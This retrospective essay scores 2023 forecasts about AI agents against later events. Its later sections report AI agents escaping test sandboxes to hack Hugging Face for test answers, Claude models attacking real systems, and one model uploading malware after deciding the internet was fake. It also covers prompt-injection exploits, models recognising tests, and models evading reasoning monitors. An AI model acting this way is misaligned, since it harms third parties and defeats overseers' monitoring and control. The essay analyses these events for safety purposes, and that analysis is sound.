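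Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by letting the model practise. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, several times. A program checks each attempt, perhaps by running tests on the code, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Some of the successful attempts include mistakes that the model made and then recovered from.

GRPO, a widely used method that Raschka describes, compares attempts within a group. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the successes and less likely to repeat the failures. If all eight fail, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from them.

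This may explain why the method arrived when it did. RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* notes that the ideas were not new, but seem to have worked for reasoning only with models from about 2024 onwards. Earlier models presumably succeeded too rarely to give training anything to reinforce. The lecture also credits more stable training methods and the clear signal from mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer.

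Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that this had become a major new stage of training in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). Models learned on their own to break problems into parts and go back over their work. *rl elicits the procedural art of reasoning* (Ericsson, 2025) described what they learn as a kind of internal scaffolding, including when to doubt a step, test a guess or backtrack. AutoGPT's developers had tried to impose these habits on GPT-4 through external code.

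The timing also fits reinforcement learning as a cause. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated that METR's time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. That meant they were doubling in under four months instead of seven or eight. The post attributed the faster growth to increased spending on reinforcement learning, and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. This is only a correlation, since companies were improving models in other ways at the same time.

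### How much the scaffold still matters

Mowshowitz had expected tinkering with scaffolds to show which weaknesses lay in the model, but clean comparisons were scarce. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) chose nine benchmarks and found that earlier researchers had tested four or more of the same models with a single scaffold on only two of them. Kapoor's team ran agents 21,730 times, varying both the model and the scaffold, at a cost of about $40,000.

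On GAIA, the test on which AutoGPT had scored about 5 percent, two scaffolds on one leaderboard scored almost the same with GPT-4.1 but 7 points apart with Claude Opus 4. A small difference in instructions could also hurt performance. One benchmark included an instruction not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld an answer it had found because it was not sure enough.

ARC-AGI-3 shows a much larger gap. The test puts an agent in unfamiliar game-like environments without explaining the rules. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, its organiser, ARC Prize, verified a score of 100 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3 percent, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 79 percent.

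Other gains reflect both better models and better scaffolds. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects, from architecture to video editing, and people judge whether a paying client would accept the result. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5 percent at the index's release to 15.8 percent with Claude Fable 5. The testers had both switched to newer models and improved the scaffolds. But in the same round, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent, so better scaffolds alone did not produce the top score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also credits both the model and an updated scaffold for completing computer tasks 1.9 times faster.

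Whether an agent can do a job at all seems to depend on the model. GPT-4 in AutoGPT's loop was hardly better than GPT-4 alone, and nobody found a scaffold that made it as capable as Claude Opus 4.6. But a scaffold can waste much of a good model's ability, as with the 30 points lost on ARC-AGI-3. Scaffolds have therefore become more important as models have improved, though not in the way the people tinkering with AutoGPT had hoped.

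### The dispute with Sarah Constantin

This bears on the argument about how soon dangerous agents would come. In *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer*, published in April 2023, Constantin accepted that a sufficiently powerful AI with its own goals would threaten humanity. She thought such an AI would need two things language models lacked: an understanding of cause and effect, to work out what its actions would lead to, and a goal that survives a change in how it represents the world. Her example was a chess program trained on one way of writing down the board, which generally could not carry its skill over to another.

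A commenter replied that people can easily connect a chess program to one that reads pictures of boards. Another pointed out that the connecting code would then be doing the translation, which the chess program could not have worked out itself. Mowshowitz's view was closer to the first commenter's. He thought that with "the whole internet tinkering at this for years", scaffolds could make goals as robust as human ones. He also expected models to grasp cause and effect as they improved, because he could not see how a model of the world could work without it.

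Mowshowitz accepted Constantin's distinction between people on autopilot, who follow familiar scripts, and people who are really thinking. An agent that could only run on autopilot would never do anything truly surprising, but it could still do much of the world's paid work.

Constantin and Mowshowitz disagreed most sharply about the financial incentive to solve these problems. Constantin thought it was weak, and that progress would have to come from rare dreamers working outside the mainstream. Mowshowitz was confident this was wrong, because anyone who solved the problems would have a real agent, and everyone could see how valuable that would be.

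Constantin conceded this point about a year later in *Rethinking AI*. She wrote that she no longer stood by the post and had underestimated how strongly large amounts of money select for people who will do difficult things. Investors had put hundreds of millions of dollars into AI-trained robots, which she had thought made no business sense. She now expected the industry to create real minds eventually. But she still thought there was something special about pursuing goals, perhaps involving awareness of one's own existence, that no current model had.

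Mowshowitz was right that the technical obstacles would be overcome but only partly right about how, since training contributed more than tinkering. The Bun project required agents to preserve a program's behaviour while its whole representation changed, which at least loosely resembles Constantin's chess problem. It is only a partial answer to her, because the old program fixed the goal from outside and the agents did not have to maintain it as their own understanding changed. Agents have also got beyond autopilot in some fields. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. A long time horizon does not show whether any agent has the self-protective kind of goal that Constantin had in mind.

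### Approval and authority

In forecast 5, Mowshowitz expected Microsoft and Google to build agents into their office products but keep them "safe". An agent might produce a document or propose an action, but a human would stay in the loop "for a good while". In forecast 11, he expected that once agents got going, economic pressure would grow to deploy more of them and give them more authority.

The best figures on approval come from coding, where agents spread first. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how often people let Claude Code act without asking for approval. New users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40 percent.

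The same experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. They had apparently stopped checking each step and begun watching for trouble instead. This looser oversight depends on the person noticing problems in time. The change makes sense if approving every step takes more effort than it saves. Someone who has approved hundreds of requests without incident has little reason to read the next one carefully.

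People still guide much of the work. In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

Forecast 5 was **right**. For about two years, a long time in this field, people normally had to approve agents' actions, though the evidence on how this practice weakened comes from programmers rather than office workers. Forecast 11 was also **right**. People gave agents more authority as the agents became more useful, and those who knew the agents best gave them the most.

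The other forecasts in this group need less room.

In forecast 6, Mowshowitz expected that agents would eventually be the right way to automate multi-step tasks of medium complexity, and that they would be useful in customer service. This was **right**, mostly because of how agents did in software. The evidence on customer service is less clear. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran every model in the same scaffold on a test of business workflows that includes customer service, and the best model completed 51 percent of the tasks.

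Forecast 7 was **right**. It said that services would help people create agents mainly through conversation with another agent. In November 2023, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users build customised versions of it by describing them in a chat, though these first versions could do little by themselves. Forecast 8 was also **right**. It said that people would commonly ask a chatbot for something and the chatbot would start an agent to do it. ChatGPT gained an agent mode in July 2025.

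Forecast 9 was that people could request a growing class of jobs in one go and expect them to go well. This forecast was **right**, and METR's horizons measure it almost directly. Forecast 10 was that a gap would widen between areas where people could trust agents and the law allowed them, and other areas, and that finding ways to "let things be messy" would cause major disruption. A gap exists, but so far it seems to depend more on what computers can check than on what regulators permit. The part about disruption is too vague to test, so the outcome is **unclear**.

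In forecast 13, Mowshowitz expected that agents that assign tasks to their users would become popular, and that many people would let agents plan their days. The most popular agents instead take assignments from their users. There are no good figures on how many people let agents plan their days, so this forecast too **cannot be judged**.

### Where agents still fall short

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a computer can mark, and agents remain weaker at other tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extended METR's measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also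 did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Agents look even less capable on ordinary work inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with a horizon extrapolated from benchmark scores. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. The gap exists partly because METR's tasks are self-contained, while a colleague's request often depends on months of shared history. Critics also told Naam that some of the companies' tasks might be impossible, which would lower the internal figures.

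Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models directly by giving them its own staff's work. The tasks included graphic design and planning research projects, and people graded the results by the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

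Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including two new ones. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two scored about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. None of the six met the staff standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

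An average of 82 percent can still leave a person with a lot to do, because the missing part may be the most important. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to check their own work would not have solved the problem.

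## The risks he forecast and the incidents that followed

Only one of the forecasts about danger had a deadline. In forecast 20, Mowshowitz predicted that by the end of 2023 people would have "set loose" the first agents on the internet, with no way to control them or shut them down. He added that those paying attention would realise there was no good way to shut down the next generation either.

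### Whether an agent could keep itself running

To keep running when people try to switch it off, an agent has to pay for computers and move to new ones when someone shuts down the old ones. ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, tested how close agents were to being able to do this. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) called the ability "autonomous replication and adaptation". An agent has it if, without help, it can make money, turn money into computing power, install itself on new machines, and recognise when a strategy has failed and try another.

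The team built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave each 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a set of files. The hardest included retraining a small language model to handle longer texts. The team chose tasks it considered easier than surviving alone on the internet, so an agent that failed most of them would be very unlikely to survive there.

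The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made a plausible plan and carried out many of its steps, then failed when something went wrong. In one test, an agent had to trick a student, who had consented, into giving up a university password, but it researched a different person with the same name. The team judged the agents "far from capable" of replicating, but warned that its tests could not rule this out for the next generation of models.

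Forecast 20 was wrong. No such agent appeared by the deadline, and the best evidence from that year suggests that none could have existed. Events in 2026 were closer to his description.

### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, could break into computer systems. The models had no direct internet access, and OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse so that the test would show their full ability. The prototype took most of the actions that followed.

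OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that the models found a way onto the internet and inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test. They broke into its systems and took the answers, using other people's accounts on four other services in the process. Hugging Face's security team, which had its own agents, detected the intrusion and stopped it. OpenAI then deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it.

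In an interview with Stokel-Walker (2026) for *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said that the agent had cheated to do what OpenAI had asked. He rejected the word "rogue", which had appeared in headlines about the agent.

Two days after the disclosure, Anthropic began to search its own records. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six runs, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the internet connection open, so the models reached these systems without escaping from anything. They took the systems for part of the exercise because their instructions said that they had no internet access.

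The three models involved behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was inside a real company's systems and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful program to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Early in that run, the model wrote in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. The newest model, a research prototype, stopped when it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic thinks this might mean more advanced models behave better, but three incidents are far too few to show it.

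In September, Muncaster (2026) reported a fourth case in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. A month later, Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* that this too had happened during testing.

These incidents don't make forecast 20 correct, even with three extra years. Nobody released the agents on purpose, the agents were pursuing test answers rather than their own survival, and their developers could turn them off. But developers have to know that an agent needs to be turned off, and nobody noticed Anthropic's earliest incidents, which took place in April, until late July. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed either. Mowshowitz's remark about the next generation has therefore held up better than the forecast it accompanied.

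### Hijacked and careless agents

Forecast 14 was that prompt injection would be a major problem for agents. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in a web page, email or file, and an agent that reads the text obeys it as if its user had written it. Mowshowitz thought people who ignored this danger and gave an agent free internet access or let it read their email would very probably regret it.

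In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, one of the tools he had expected people to regard as "known to be safe". An attacker could email someone hidden instructions. When the recipient later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could read the email and leak private company data to the attacker. The recipient did not have to click anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

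Developers can fix such flaws one at a time, but the underlying weakness is harder to remove. A language model receives its user's request and the contents of an email as a single stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates instructions from information. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that developers may never fully eliminate the problem, and advised them to limit the damage a hijacked system could do. OpenAI wrote the same month that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, was unlikely ever to be completely solved.

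Mowshowitz was right about the problem in forecast 14, but he probably exaggerated the odds for any one person, since nobody has shown that most people who connect an agent to their email regret it.

In forecast 16, Mowshowitz expected that at least one system would be widely deployed or distributed when it "really, really shouldn't have been". The best candidate is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025 under another name. Early in 2026 it became popular about as quickly as AutoGPT had. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, takes orders through chat apps such as WhatsApp, and can read email, change files and run commands. According to its documentation, no setup was perfectly secure, and in February the firm Koi Security reported 341 malicious extensions in the library that users downloaded them from.

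That month Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described watching OpenClaw delete the contents of Yue's inbox. Yue had told it to suggest deletions and wait for approval, which had worked on a small trial inbox. The real inbox was so much larger that the scaffold had to condense the history to fit the context window, and the condensed version left out the instruction to wait. Yue could not stop the agent by phone and had to run to the computer.

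Forecast 16 was **right**. Seth Herd argued in 2023 that users could and should tell their agents to check before doing harm. Yue, a specialist, did almost exactly that, but the safeguard failed because an instruction in a prompt works only while the scaffold keeps it there.

In forecast 12, Mowshowitz predicted pressure to take agents "off the leash", so that they would put their goals first and give less weight to morality or harm to others. The clearest case is the Hugging Face test, for which OpenAI deliberately made its models less likely to refuse. But it did this to measure them, and it has pushed the models it sells to refuse more. Many users have also stopped approving each of an agent's actions, though more for convenience than for moral reasons. The forecast was **right**, because Mowshowitz predicted only that the pressure would exist, not that developers would always give in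 to it.

In forecast 15, Mowshowitz predicted that some people would be "deeply stupid" with agents and that the sums they lost would grow by orders of magnitude. He promised to laugh when the losses involved cryptocurrency. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record. Futurism's account of Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the hijacking was the only new element and that the attackers could have carried out the other steps without AI.

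It is impossible to tell whether forecast 15 came true. Examples of carelessness with agents are easy to find, and the Binance loss was enormous. But that loss came from a planned theft rather than from someone foolishly wasting money, and it is unclear how much of the $6.3 billion the hackers could have taken without the tool. A single loss also doesn't show that losses are rising.

### Finding danger and releasing anyway

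Forecasts 18 and 19 were about the people who test models before release. In forecast 18, Mowshowitz said that ARC's evaluators would not find it trivial to test any model worthy of the name GPT-5. This was **right** but understated, since a test of GPT-5.6 Sol and its unreleased companion ended in a break-in at another company.

Testers have also begun to run out of hard tests. On December 1, 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The conditions favoured the models because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them some extra access. Even so, the institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

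Good behaviour is also becoming harder to measure. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and noted that the model showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere.

In forecast 19, he predicted that evaluators would most likely go on to find something that everyone involved had once considered a reason not to release a model. Everyone would then announce "safeguards", loosen their standards and release the model anyway.

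OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, rated each model's risk from "low" to "critical", both before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if safeguards brought the risk down to "medium", and could continue developing it only if they brought the risk down to "high". Mowshowitz later described "critical", in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, as a level at which a company should stop training. His summary is stricter than the framework, which let OpenAI continue if its safeguards reduced the risk enough.

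OpenAI replaced these rules in April 2025. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* kept only two levels, High and Critical, and dropped the requirement to bring a model's risk down to "medium". Safeguards now had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before a model at either level was released, and also during development if the model was Critical. An internal group reviews whether the safeguards meet this standard, and OpenAI's leaders decide. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to a Critical model.

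OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) on September 1 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it within days. Fadilpašić (2026) noted in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that this was about a month after a pause on safety grounds. GPT-6.2 Astra, also rated Critical, followed on November 17.

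OpenAI at first restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and it added monitors that could halt an agent mid-task. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful requests in a set designed to get around its training, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also recreated the temptation behind the Hugging Face incident by giving models very hard problems and a way to cheat. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the forbidden targets in 56 percent of tests. GPT-6 Astra never did, but Mowshowitz considered that model highly aware of tests too, which makes its result less reassuring.

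One of the main safeguards was weakening at the same time. The monitors work partly by reading the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) noted that OpenAI's safety report on the model described a substantial decline in how well this works. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading such monitoring. Mowshowitz granted that OpenAI's precautions "are not nothing" but did not expect them to be enough when it mattered most.

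Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is the best counterexample, although its limits on access did not hold completely. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld the model from the public because it worried that the model would help hackers. It gave access to 40 large technology firms so that they could fix their weaknesses first (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*). Within days, an unauthorised group reportedly gained access through one of Anthropic's suppliers (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*).

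Forecast 19 was **right but late**. Mowshowitz expected this of GPT-5, but the clearest case came a generation later. OpenAI had changed its rule 17 months before the change mattered for Astra, so it did not rewrite the rule to fit that model. But the change replaced a fixed standard with the judgement of OpenAI's own leaders, and Astra, the first Critical model, passed.

### Whether the early alarms worked

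Mowshowitz had wanted people to build weak agents early, so that problems would appear gradually and while there was still time to correct them. Over the whole period, problems did appear that way. Agents could barely open a web page in 2023, and in 2024 they wasted programmers' time. Serious break-ins did not happen until 2026, and the known damage from the laboratories' tests was limited.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network. By December, models were beating the institute's hardest one, and eight months is little time for a country's companies to prepare for attackers that capable.

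People also missed some of the early warning signs. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes how, in May, agents used an internal server to communicate with one another, which nobody had intended. In early July, agents compromised the same server and caused an outage. The break-in at Hugging Face came later, through another flaw in the same software.

The large alarm did lead to corrections. Anthropic found its own incidents only because OpenAI had published the first one, and it stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it saw signs of trouble. *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the company later added real-time monitoring and stronger isolation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on its largest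 planned run. OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

OpenAI said it was also rewriting its framework because models were reaching the dangers it had imagined in that document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28 and released GPT-6 Astra about six weeks after disclosing the break-in.

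Governments have moved more slowly. In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Some lawyers think an exemption for research puts such tests outside the EU's AI Act. Neither inquiry has stopped a release.

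The strongest evidence for Mowshowitz's argument comes from the Hugging Face case. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that protect its public products while it tested its most capable model, and it believes they would have prevented the incident. Companies had built those safeguards through experience with weaker agents, as Mowshowitz had hoped.

One warning sign he discussed, Amjad Masad's test of whether an agent could make money by itself, has been much less evident. A reader of the post said that an agent that profited from small price differences between markets would worry them only a little, while one that got rich by manipulating people would be a "HUGE RED WAILING" alarm. On an illustrative page of its 2023 framework, OpenAI rated a model that could acquire resources, for example by completing a job on a freelance website, as only a medium risk, which would not have blocked its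 release.

The best-documented trials do not meet Masad's test. In 2025, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office, with people to stock the shelves. The shop lost money in its first month and did better later that year, although staff could still talk the agent into bad deals. In tests, agents can now complete some freelance projects to a client's standard, but people find the work and hand it over. During the run in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems, it needed a phone number to open an email account and tried several ways to get the money for one. All failed, so it found a free email service instead and continued the attack.
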